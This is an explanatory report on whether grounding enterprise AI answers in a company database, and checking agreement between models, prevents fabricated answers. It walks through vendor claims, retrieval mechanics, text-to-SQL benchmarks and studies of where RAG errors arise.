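# Can a Fixed Database and Agreement Between Models Stop an Enterprise AI System from Making Up Answers?

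## What do vendors claim, and what counts as a fabricated answer?

An enterprise question-answering system is software that takes questions in ordinary language from a company's staff or customers and writes answers based on the company's own records. C3 AI's *What Makes C3 Generative AI Unique* (2024) gives the typical cases of a paper mill operator who wants to know why marks keep appearing on the tissue and an analyst at a financial firm who needs a bond's maturity date. The answer is usually in a manual, contract or spreadsheet, and the system saves the person from searching for it. These systems now commonly write the answer with a large language model ("model" from here on), a program trained on text that writes one piece at a time, choosing each by probability.

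Models sometimes write fluent answers that are wrong or unsupported, and the company using them has to deal with the consequences. Singla's *Which Support AI Actually Prevents Hallucinations?* describes a 2024 ruling in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its support chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist.

Vendors sell two remedies for made-up answers. Grounding means giving the model material from a chosen source, here the company's database, and asking it to answer from that material. This is usually done through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model. An agreement check means asking several models the same question and treating agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Both plausibly reduce errors, but some vendors write as if errors could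 no longer happen, which needs different evidence.

### How a model comes to write an answer it has no basis for

A model writes a sentence piece by piece. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next piece (a word, part of a word or a number), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The notice period is", the pieces "30", "60" and "90" will all get relatively high probabilities, because contracts in the training text often continue that way. This procedure doesn't look up facts. C3 AI's *Can the Generative AI Hallucination Problem be Overcome?* (2023) compares it to the predictive keyboard on a phone, which is fair as a description of the mechanics.

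The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Engineers who build on models have to plan for this. Chris Jeganathan, a group lead at the data company Palantir, told Software Engineering Daily in 2024 that the task was to build trust in a system whose central component is "non-deterministic by nature".

A language model produces a probable continuation whether or not the training text or the supplied passages cover the question well. When they do, the continuation is often true. C3 AI describes a consumer chatbot that was asked how many storeys the C3 AI office building has and wrongly answered 12. C3 AI suggests that most of the office buildings in the training text may have had 12 storeys. That explanation is speculation about one model, but the error is typical in that the answer was a believable number for an office block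 but wasn't based on information about the building.

C3 AI attributes such guesses to training on unverified text from the internet. That explains why models repeat other people's mistakes, but it doesn't explain the 12 storeys, because the model was missing information and would have had the same gap if trained only on true statements. The vendor Prem AI gives a better explanation, which it credits to OpenAI researchers in 2025. Developers test models with scoring that rewards right answers and usually treats "I don't know" as a failure. On a question with four equally likely answers, a guess earns a quarter of a point on average and declining earns nothing, so training towards high scores favours guessing. If the scoring deducted a full point for each wrong answer, a guess would lose half a point on average, and declining would be the better policy.

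Abstention means declining to answer, for example by telling the user that the database does not contain the answer. A system can often reduce its errors by answering fewer questions, so abstention matters when interpreting any figure a vendor quotes. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers rather than declines or passes to a person.

### False, unsupported and fabricated answers

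The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An employee asks for the notice period in a supply contract. The company's database holds the 2022 contract, which sets the period at 60 days, and a 2025 amendment that raises it to 90 days, so the right answer is 90 days.

A false answer contains something untrue, whether or not a passage supports it. "60 days" is false, although it was true until the amendment.

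An answer is unsupported if it makes a claim that the supplied passages don't back up, even if the claim is true. Suppose the search finds both documents and the model writes that the 2025 amendment shortened the notice period from 90 days to 60. That answer is unsupported because the passages contain both numbers but don't show that the amendment made this change.

A fabricated answer contains content that the model produced without a source. For example, the answer "30 days, under clause 14.3" is fabricated if neither document sets a 30-day period or has a clause 14.3.

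An answer often fits all of these descriptions, as the invented clause does, but some answers fit only some of them. Suppose the search finds only the 2022 contract, and the model writes "60 days" and cites the page. The answer is fully supported, because the number is on that page, but it is false, and an employee who relies on it will send notice a month late. Suppose instead that, after the same search, the model writes "90 days" because that period is common in the supply contracts it was trained on. This answer is unsupported and fabricated, but it happens to be true, so the employee comes to no harm.

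It is much easier to check whether the passages support an answer than whether the answer is true. A reviewer or a second program can check support by comparing the answer with the passages. But to see that "60 days" is false, the reviewer has to know about the amendment, which the search failed to find. A vendor who tests only for support and reports the result as accuracy will therefore count the 60-day answer as correct.

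People use the word "hallucination" for false, unsupported and fabricated answers alike, which hides the differences between them. Sources also disagree on narrower terms. C3 AI calls an error "intrinsic" when the output contradicts the source material, and "extrinsic" when the source material does not support it. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, gives an example in which a user supplies an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. They classify this contradiction as an "external" hallucination, but it would be intrinsic under C3 AI's definition.

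Companies also differ on how much the word covers. Shoeibi and colleagues list eight subtypes for EY, the professional services firm. These include an overconfident tone, inconsistent answers on repeated runs, and outdated references, though in the last case they think the model itself "has no issues". The 60-day answer is a hallucination on that list but probably not by C3 AI's two definitions, since it matches the text that the model received. Two companies could therefore truthfully report different numbers of hallucinations from the same log of answers.

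### What the vendors have promised

C3 AI made one of the plainest promises, writing on 31 August 2023 that its product "by design eliminates hallucinations" and offering "Deterministic answers. No hallucination." on 13 September 2024. According to the 2023 article, a retrieval program fetches relevant information from the company's data, the model turns that information into prose, and a safeguard stops the model from responding to questions it cannot answer. In 2024 C3 AI added that the product answers only when it is "certain the answer is correct".

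The design falls short of the slogans. "Deterministic" describes a system that gives the same answer to the same question, and C3 AI wants two employees who ask the same thing to get identical replies. A system that tells every employee "60 days" meets that standard. C3 AI also wants the replies to be correct, but consistency does not make them correct. The safeguard helps only when it can detect that the data doesn't contain an answer, and the 2022 contract makes the question about the notice period look answerable.

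*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) collects similar promises that legal publishers made in 2023. Casetext, a legal software company that Thomson Reuters acquired, wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations. Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and colleagues tested products from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis and judged the claims overstated. The LexisNexis promise also covers only citations. Read literally, it holds as long as every cited case exists, even if a case does not support the point it is cited for.

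By 2026 Thomson Reuters was emphasizing different terms. Ramanathan (2026), in *CoCounsel Legal*, introduced a new version of the company's assistant for lawyers by saying that "our north star was accuracy and reliability". In a May press release, Thomson Reuters (2026) promoted "fiduciary-grade AI, our standard for accuracy, accountability and trust". In an August release, Thomson Reuters (2026) described the assistant as "grounded in the trusted authority of Westlaw and Practical Law", the company's two legal databases. Because "fiduciary-grade" specifies no error and no rate, it is harder to refute than "eliminates", which a single bad answer would disprove. The company's chief product officer, David Wong, was more direct in FastForward's *Thomson Reuters unveils AI agent for legal research*. He spoke of work to mitigate the risk of hallucination and urged customers to check their work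 every time.

Some vendors still make absolute claims. Cognetryx, a small vendor that sells to regulated industries, presents "zero-hallucination as a property of the architecture". Singla's 2026 comparison of nine customer-support products, published on the website of the vendor Fini, ranks Fini first and credits it with "98% accuracy with zero hallucinations" over more than two million queries. Prem AI, which sells to the same kind of customer, is more careful. When asked whether zero hallucination is possible, it answers "Not at the model level".

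Retab, which sells software for extracting data from documents, promotes agreement checks in *The k-LLM Consensus Playbook*, which opens with "One LLM is clever, five that agree are trustworthy." Retab reports that the method raised accuracy on three-page invoices from 92% to 99.1%, and on handwritten claims from 78% to 94.7%. Those gains are large, but the task is narrower than answering an employee's question from a whole database, because the software already has the right document and must only copy out the right fields. Retab's sample code also calls the same model five times. Repeated calls can expose an answer that varies by chance, but they can't show how a model with different training would answer. If the model consistently tends to misread a certain kind of invoice, all five calls may well agree on the misreading.

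### What a reliability claim can mean

Some vendors claim only that errors are rarer than before, or rarer than with another product. Google Cloud's *Contextual AI*, a customer story about a company that builds RAG systems, uses the phrase "low-hallucination AI". Contextual AI's *why does enterprise ai hallucinate* calls access to the right information the "only reliable way to reduce" the problem. Such claims can be true and useful, but they need a baseline. One vendor may halve its error rate from 40% to 20% and another from 2% to 1%, but a sensible customer would use the two products differently.

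A stronger claim is that the measured error rate stays below a stated limit. Such a claim depends on how errors are measured. Thomson Reuters said in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) that its AI research tool for Westlaw reached "approximately 90%" accuracy, while the Stanford test had put the figure at 42%. A gap that wide suggests that the two sides were measuring different things. They may have used different questions or defined accuracy differently.

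Fini's figures raise the same problem within a single sentence. If 98% accuracy applies to all two million queries, about 40,000 of them did not get an accurate answer, yet Fini counts none of these as hallucinations. The system may have passed those queries to a person, or it may have quoted outdated help pages. A customer would want to know which, because a support line can handle handovers much more easily than wrong answers.

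Coverage also changes the figures. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, declines 30 and gets 7 wrong. Its error rate is 7% of the questions asked and 10% of the answers given, and a vendor can honestly quote either number.

A system can make errors even if a test finds none. If graders check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be 1%, because a system with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At 1,000 questions a day, that system would give about ten wrong answers daily.

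The strongest claim is a hard guarantee that a given kind of error cannot occur on any question. "By design eliminates" and "a property of the architecture" are both claims of this kind. A single counterexample refutes a hard guarantee. Proving one requires showing that it follows from how the system works, because no number of good answers is enough.

Narrow guarantees of this kind exist. Singla describes the vendor Inbenta's older, symbolic software, which matches a customer's question to text that the company has already approved. It generates no new text, so it cannot invent a policy, but it may miss a question whose phrasing falls outside its vocabulary. The guarantee covers only fabrication. If the approved text included both the 2022 contract and the 2025 amendment, the software could still match the employee's question to the old clause and return 60 days. A RAG system loses this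 protection when a model rewrites the retrieved text, but it can answer questions that nobody prepared for.

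## How does answering from a fixed database reduce fabrication?

A RAG system completes most of the steps in answering the notice-period question before the model writes anything. Software prepares the company's documents when they enter the database, then searches them each time someone asks a question. Microsoft describes the steps in its documentation for Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a product that connects a model to a company's files. Microsoft is retiring the product in favour of Foundry IQ, but the steps are standard.

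### From document to prompt

The software first splits each document into passages. Microsoft's default limit is 1,024 tokens per passage. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's file search tool uses 800 tokens per passage and overlaps neighbouring passages by 400, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage appears whole in the next. Microsoft recommends shorter passages for documents full of direct facts and longer ones where the facts need context.

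Suppose three of the resulting passages matter here: the notice clause of the 2022 contract (clause 14.2), the 2025 amendment to it, and a clause that makes invoices payable within 60 days.

An embedding model, a program trained to turn text into a list of numbers, converts each passage into such a list, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. OpenAI's tool uses 256 numbers per passage by default. When the employee asks the question, the same program converts it too, and the search ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, where q is the question's vector and p the passage's:

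cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The top line is the dot product, which is the sum of each number in q multiplied by the number in the same position in p. The bottom line is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The invented vectors below have three numbers each, and the question's vector is (3, 4, 0), with length 5.

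| Passage | Vector | Dot product with question | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 14.2 (60 days' notice) | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| 2025 amendment (90 days' notice) | (2, 2, 1) | 14 | 3 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Payment clause (60 days to pay) | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 5 | 12/25 = 0.48 |

The payment clause contains the words "60 days" but scores low because it covers a different subject. The old clause scores slightly above the amendment that replaced it because cosine similarity measures closeness of meaning and does not account for dates. The employee can still get the right answer because the system passes on more than one passage.

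Vector search is weaker on exact strings such as a contract number, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. OpenAI's *Retrieval* lets developers set how much weight each gets. The Azure service also uses the conversation so far to turn one question into several searches, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)*. This lets an employee follow up with "and for the other supplier?" and still get a useful search.

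Next, a re-ranking model reorders the best candidates. It typically processes the question and a passage together, which takes longer than comparing two precomputed vectors but estimates relevance more accurately. This is fast enough for a few dozen passages but too slow for the whole database.

Finally, the software builds the prompt, the text that the model will continue. It contains the top passages, the question, the earlier conversation and some instructions. Microsoft suggests "Please answer using retrieved documents only, and without using your knowledge", along with a request to cite a document for every claim. Azure includes five passages by default, which at 1,024 tokens each total at most 5,120 tokens, or under 4,000 words. A model that answers from the database therefore receives only a few pages of it for each question.

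### Why the passages help

The passages change the probabilities the model uses to choose each piece of its answer. With the amendment in the prompt, "90" should get most of the probability, because models learn in training that answers following a document usually repeat information from it. Copying a number from the prompt is also much easier than recalling one from training.

The search can supply facts that the model had no chance to learn. A private supply contract was probably never in the training text, and an amendment signed last week certainly wasn't. Microsoft warns that even events from before a model's training cutoff may be missing from its training data. A company can update the database by adding a file, which is much cheaper than retraining a model.

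A cited passage also lets the employee check the answer, though it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the system invents a clause 14.3, an employee who looks for it in the contract will find that it doesn't exist.

### When the model writes a database query

Document search works best when the answer is in one or two passages, and it is poor at counting. If a manager asks how many supply contracts have a notice period longer than 60 days, a search that returns five passages from thousands of contracts can't supply the answer.

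The company may, however, keep its contract terms in a table with one row per contract. The model can then write a query in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases, and ordinary database software can run it. Researchers call this text-to-SQL. Early systems relied on fixed templates and hand-written grammars, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recounts, and current ones mostly use large language models. For the manager's question, the model might write:

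`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM contracts WHERE type = 'supply' AND notice_days > 60;`

If the database returns 212, exactly 212 rows in the table meet those conditions. The same query on the same data will return 212 every time, because no language model is involved in the counting.

However, the model still determines what the database counts. Suppose the table also has a column called `original_notice_days`, which records the notice period before any amendment. A query on that column would run without an error and return an exact count based on the wrong notice periods. The model usually writes the reply too, and it could report 212 contracts as "212 suppliers" even though some suppliers have several contracts. A company can avoid the second mistake by displaying the database's result directly, but questions that people ask in their own words still have to be translated into queries.

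### How often are the queries right?

One early test came from data.world, a vendor whose products use knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph represents data as things and the named relations between them, such as a claim and the policy it falls under. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) put 43 insurance questions to GPT-4 with two prompts. In one, they gave the definitions of 13 database tables and asked for SQL. In the other, they described the business concepts and their relations and asked for a query on the graph. Software ran each query and compared the result with that of an expert's query.

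GPT-4 was right 16.7% of the time with SQL and 54.2% with the graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, it was never right with SQL and right a little over a third of the time with the graph. Some SQL queries named columns that didn't exist, filtered on values that weren't in the data, or joined tables incorrectly. A database normally rejects a query with an invented column, but a bad join can return a believable result.

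All three authors worked at data.world, so they had an interest in the outcome. The graph prompt also gave GPT-4 business information that the table definitions lacked, which may explain more of the gap than the use of a graph does. The scoring was strict enough that a query counted as wrong if it returned a claim's internal identifier instead of its claim number, though a user might have found the rest of the result useful.

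Models have since improved at this task. For the vendor dbt Labs, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 of the questions 20 times each in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. On the original tables, the accuracy of direct SQL rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 to 64.5% with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

dbt Labs sells a semantic layer, which is a set of approved business measures and the categories by which users can break them down. The model picks a measure and categories, and ordinary software writes the SQL. On the original tables, the layer couldn't handle three of the 11 questions at all. The team then had a model design three extra tables to cover all 11. With those in place, the two models scored 98.2% and 100% through the layer, against 90.0% and 84.1% with direct SQL. Those are excellent scores, but they come from questions that the tables were built to answer.

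Ganz and Perigaud put more weight on how the two methods fail. When the layer can't answer a question, it returns an error message, whereas direct SQL may return a plausible wrong number. This is an advantage for a company that reports figures to its board. But if the model picks the wrong approved measure, the software will calculate that measure correctly and the user will see a normal-looking answer instead of an error.

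On other enterprise benchmarks, scores range from under 10% to over 90%. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. By May 2026, the best entry on its 547-question Snowflake version had reached 90.31%, compared with 23.58% for a baseline using OpenAI's o1-preview. These scores should be read with caution. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found faulty questions or reference answers in 62.8% of the 121 examples they could audit, though they checked a version from before the organisers updated the reference queries in October 2025.

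Larger databases make it harder to write correct queries. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on databases of about 10, 50 and 170 tables. Of the queries that ran, 87.4%, 74.9% and 68.7% respectively returned the correct result. On the largest databases, nearly a third of the queries that ran returned the wrong result without any error message.

Company-specific rules cause even more trouble. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,066 questions from real business use, and 96% of them required knowledge that was in neither the question nor the table definitions, such as how the company defines a measure. The best system scored 6.8% without that knowledge, 15.9% with the relevant company document and 21.4% with short extracts chosen by experts. On a sample of 212 questions, human experts scored 33.5% without the documents and 84.0% with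 the extracts. This suggests that many of the questions are close to unanswerable without the rules. But the system still failed on most questions when it had the rules, so missing information explains only part of its low score.

Results also depend on how a company uses the model. In *Beyond the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, given one attempt at each query, scored at most 9.00% on 300 questions from BEAVER, a benchmark built from private company databases. A more elaborate system using the same model scored 82.63% on Spider 2.0's Snowflake version. Both the questions and the set-ups differ, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the gap. A buyer who sees only the higher figure could badly misjudge how the product will perform on their own data. Newer models probably do better on all these tests, but a company would still need to test them on its own tables.

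### Adding rules around the query

Writing down what the data means is an easy way to improve accuracy. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau (2026) gave three models a short document of business definitions, which raised their accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points. The choice of model made little difference by comparison.

Software can also check a query before running it. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, built a system that checks each query for approved formulas, required filters and limits on which rows the user may see. If a query breaks a rule, the software lists the faults and asks the model to revise it, up to three times. Queries that passed these checks never broke the filter or access rules, whichever of four models wrote them. The scoring used the same checks as the system, so the design nearly guarantees this result. The model still had to recognise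 when a question asked for a measure that the company had never defined, and even the strongest model sometimes failed to do so.

A query can pass every check and still answer the wrong question. In a follow-up to the knowledge-graph study, data.world (2024) tested a system that checked queries against rules about the business concepts and returned "unknown" if three attempts to repair a query failed. The system was right on 72.55% of questions, declined 8% and was wrong on 19.44%, so about 21% of the answers it gave were wrong.

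### Safeguards for written answers

The simplest check in a document system is a relevance threshold. The software discards passages that score below a set level, and if none remain, the system responds that it found no answer. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.7 would drop the payment clause and keep both notice clauses. OpenAI lets developers choose a threshold between 0 and 1, with a default of 0. Microsoft offers five levels of strictness and defaults to the third.

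Raising the threshold removes distracting passages but can remove useful ones too. A score above the threshold also doesn't mean that a passage contains the answer. If an employee asks about the notice clause in a contract that isn't in the database, notice clauses from other contracts may still score above 0.9 because they cover the same subject.

Developers can also require a citation for every claim. Ordinary software can then catch invented sources by matching each citation's label to a passage in the prompt, but this check can't show whether the passage supports the claim. The model writes the citations itself and sometimes leaves them out. When this happens, Microsoft recommends using a stronger model or a more emphatic instruction.

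A second model usually checks whether the passages support each sentence of the draft answer. Suppose the draft says that the notice period is 90 days and that leaving early carries no fee. The checker should accept the first claim and flag the second, because no passage mentions a fee. The system can then delete the flagged claim, ask for a new draft or decline to answer.

Some products score the answer as a whole instead. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes software that gives each response one score for how well the source supports it and another for relevance to the question. If a developer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the software blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either. In one of AWS's examples, the source gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge,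 so the source doesn't support the answer even though it contains the number. A single support score is simpler to use, but it may hide one unsupported sentence in a long answer.

Strict checking can penalise correct answers. In AWS's default mode, even a reasonable inference lowers the support score. Suppose an answer uses the 90-day period to calculate that notice for 31 December must be sent by 2 October. That date is correct and is what the employee needs, but including it could lower the score. AWS offers a second mode that allows for reasoning. In either mode, the checker would pass "60 days" if the search did not retrieve the amendment.

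### What "restricted to the database" means

Software can control exactly which database passages go into the prompt. Azure's access controls, for example, filter search results by the user's group membership. If an employee isn't allowed to read a contract, the model never receives its passages and can't copy them, however the employee phrases the question.

The instruction to use only those passages is much weaker, because it is more text in the prompt and works by making some answers more probable than others. Azure's "Limit responses to your data" setting is on by default. Microsoft says that with it on, the model "attempts to only rely on your documents", but notes on its troubleshooting page that the setting "isn't a hard switch". In its main documentation, Microsoft describes developers' own instructions as "only guidance".

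Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, has a similar setting. Microsoft tells developers to turn off "general knowledge" if they want answers based only on their chosen sources. But a Microsoft support note describes a customer whose assistant still seemed to mix in things it had learned in training after the setting was turned off. The cause is uncertain, and one complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

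A model told to answer only from the retrieved passages can still use what it learned in training. That learning is spread across billions of numbers, which the model uses for everything it does. The same numbers that let it read English and recognise that "terminate" and "end" mean the same thing in a contract also hold what it learned about notice periods in other contracts. No setting in these products removes that knowledge while leaving the ability to read. The instruction also doesn't remove any words from the model's vocabulary. If the passages contain only "60" and "90", the model is much less likely to write "30", but it still can.

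## How can an answer drawn from the database still be wrong?

The error behind a wrong answer often occurs before the model writes anything. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a typical RAG system and asked it 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. About 27% of the answers were wrong, and a program assigned each of these to the stage that caused it. The team then changed the system to split documents at sentence boundaries and pass more passages to the model, and repeated the test.

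| Stage that caused the error | Original system | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents into passages | 239 | 88 |
| Search | 262 | 130 |
| Re-ranking | 59 | 28 |
| Writing the answer | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

About two thirds of the original errors arose before the writing stage. Fabricated content, which vendors promise to remove, was the main fault in only 34 of the 832 wrong answers. This division by stage is rough, though. When the team classified 377 of the errors by hand, they agreed with the program on the stage for only 57.8% of them, and they attributed more errors to the search than the program did (161 against 127).

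### Faults in the database

Leung and colleagues did not count faults in the documents themselves, but a company has to deal with those too. If nobody uploaded the 2025 amendment, for example, no search will find it.

A gap in the documents can also lead a model to answer "no" when it should say that it doesn't know. One test question was how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising, and the system answered that the company hadn't raised any money. Similarly, if a supply contract doesn't mention a fee for leaving early, the system may tell an employee that there is no fee, even though a separate price schedule sets one.

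Outdated documents are harder to catch, because nothing in the 2022 contract shows that a later document changed it. If the search finds both the contract and the amendment, the model has to work out which one applies. That is easy if the amendment states that it replaces clause 14.2, but much harder if two versions of a travel policy are undated, or if the date is on a title page stored in a different passage. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises a benchmark by Zhang and Wu (2026), in which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. A company can reduce this risk by storing a date and status with every passage and by keeping replaced versions out of the search.

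### How the right passage gets lost

Splitting a document can separate a fact from the words that identify it. This accounted for 207 of the 239 splitting errors. One question asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search gave it a low score. The same could happen with an amendment. If one passage ends with the supplier's name and the next begins "this period shall be 90 days", the second passage doesn't show whose period it is, or even that it concerns notice. Larger passages keep facts with the words that identify them, but they mix several subjects, which makes them weaker matches for any one question.

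The most common search error was missing a passage needed to answer the question. This is especially likely when a question asks about two things. When Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of two companies, all the top passages were about only one of them. An employee who asks which of two suppliers requires longer notice could easily get half an answer for the same reason.

The search can also return passages that are related to the question but don't contain the answer. When asked which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium, the test system answered New York. The documents didn't give the exchange, but some highly ranked passages mentioned New York in other contexts. This mistake is more likely with company contracts because many follow a template. Another supplier's notice clause may differ from the right one only in the number of days, and if the system uses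 the wrong clause, its citation will still lead to a real contract.

Re-ranking can discard a passage that the search has already found. One question was which of two defendants had received the longer prison sentence. The search found passages giving both prison terms, but the re-ranker scored the one with the eight-year term too low to reach the model, so the system named the defendant who had received four years. Giving the model more passages makes this error less likely, but it also adds irrelevant text that can mislead the model.

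### The limits of vector search

Better training can prevent some of these misses, but vector search also has a mathematical limit. A short list of numbers can represent only so many different search results. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) works out how long the list has to be.

Suppose a database has n passages, and that for every possible group of k passages there should be a question vector that retrieves exactly that group. Suppose also that the lowest score inside the group must beat the highest score outside it by at least 2γ, so that small disturbances don't change the result. If all vectors have length 1 and contain d numbers, then

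d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. The proof compares volumes. Questions that retrieve different groups need vectors at least 2γ apart, so a ball of radius γ around one question's vector never overlaps the ball around another's. All these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. There has to be one ball for each of the C(n, k) groups, and rearranging gives the formula.

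With a million passages and a required gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), each vector needs at least 12 numbers for groups of two passages, 52 for groups of ten and 425 for groups of 100. OpenAI's file search tool uses 256 numbers per vector by default, which is above the minimum for groups of ten but below it for groups of 100. The limit therefore matters little for a question that one or two clauses can answer, but more for a request such as "find every supply contract with a penalty clause".

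In practice, embedding models fail well before they reach this limit. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing, and two profiles match. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the matching profiles into their top 100 results. Keyword search scored almost perfectly, but it depends on exact words. When the team replaced the items in a smaller version of the test with synonyms, keyword search's score fell by nearly 90%, below the scores of most embedding models.

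Later work makes it unlikely that vector size is the obstacle in LIMIT, although Weller and colleagues took their results as evidence that it is. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that vectors of only five numbers could in principle represent all the right answers in LIMIT, whereas the models that failed used at least 1,024. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that, for groups of a fixed size, the vector length needed for the best possible separation grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages. A database can therefore grow a thousandfold without needing vectors anywhere near a thousand times as long.

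Turning a new question into the right vector seems to be the harder problem. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed in 20 retrieval datasets and computed the best question vectors they could find. On nearly all the datasets, these would have retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The embedding models' own question vectors rarely retrieved more than half, even after extra training on similar questions. On one group of difficult datasets, the larger model retrieved 98% of the right documents for questions it had trained on, but only about 25% for new ones.

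Search can also get worse as a database grows, because irrelevant passages have more chances to score highly by accident. When S and colleagues added about a million passages from a web-search dataset to a science collection, the share of correct documents in the top ten results fell by roughly 20%. A company that tests a system on 1,000 documents should therefore test it again after loading the rest.

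One remedy is to store a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole passage. After training on LIMIT, a system of this kind got 98% of the right profiles into its top ten, compared with about 40% for single vectors. The extra vectors require more storage and more computation per search. Many companies will probably start by adding keyword search, which needs less of both.

### Errors with the right passage in the prompt

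The model can still get the answer wrong when the search has worked. Misreading was the main fault in 178 of the 272 writing errors. One question was about the sentences two defendants received in separate judgments. The system gave the correct sentence for one, but for the other it reported only a right to appeal within 30 days. In another case, the system added two figures from the passages and reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million, when the correct figure was $30 million. It also said that a board change in December came before one in October of the same year.

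Some answers contain material that isn't in the passages. When asked for a patient's medical history, the system described Parkinson's disease, although the records showed a generally healthy person. It also used general financial knowledge to estimate a company's total liabilities, although the documents didn't give enough information to calculate them. The program classified only four of the 832 errors as coming from knowledge learned in training. Leung and colleagues attribute the low number to the questions, which concerned details the model was unlikely to have learned. A company whose staff ask about tax rules or well-known products may see more of these errors, because the model has plenty of outside knowledge to add.

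Better search doesn't remove writing errors. In the second run, total errors fell by more than a third, but writing errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. One likely reason is that the model had the right passage for more questions, and so had more chances to misread one.

Citations can fail at this stage too. Suppose the amendment extends the notice period to 90 days only for the buyer, and the model writes "either party must give 90 days' notice" with a citation to the amendment. The amendment contains the number but doesn't support the claim about the supplier. An employee who opens the page and sees "90 days" may well stop reading before noticing the error. A citation at the end of a long sentence can also support only part of it.

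### Do models decline when the passages lack the answer?

If the search fails, the system can still avoid an error by declining to answer. Researchers call passages "sufficient context" if they contain enough to answer the question, which in this report means enough to answer it correctly. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, under which the passages need only support a plausible answer, even if it is false. By that definition, the 2022 contract alone is sufficient for the notice-period question.

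Joren and colleagues labelled 115 sets of questions and passages by hand and tested five models current in 2024. In their prompt, they told the models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", but didn't mention that the models could decline to answer.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 37 distinct questions, with 147 runs in each condition. In one condition, the model got true but off-topic passages and was told to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information". In another, it got no passages and could use its own knowledge, and it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. It therefore knew most of the answers it declined to give when the passages were irrelevant.

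In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models with missing evidence and with misleading evidence. For missing evidence, Setiawan chose passages that the search had ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. For misleading evidence, Setiawan replaced the right answer in a passage with a false one and placed that passage among four without an answer. One altered passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of a song.

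| Test | Passages supplied | Instruction about declining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Not enough to answer | None | 15.4% to 40.4% wrong answers, 50.0% to 73.1% declined |
| Fasolino | True but off-topic | Reply "Not enough information" | 100% declined |
| Setiawan | Related, without the answer | Abstain if information is lacking | About 1% or less answered |
| Setiawan | One with a planted false answer, four without an answer | Abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% answered on average |

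The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the 2024 results and the two low-error results from 2026, since a model is more likely to decline when it has an explicit way to do so. But they can't explain all of it, because models sometimes decline without such instructions. *Cartridges++* (2026) tested models with questions about one document while supplying another from the same field, and never mentioned declining. Standard set-ups still declined between 36% and 98% of the time. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports much worse results for other models, which answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions whose passages were insufficient. Some also refused up to 29.7% of questions whose passages were sufficient.

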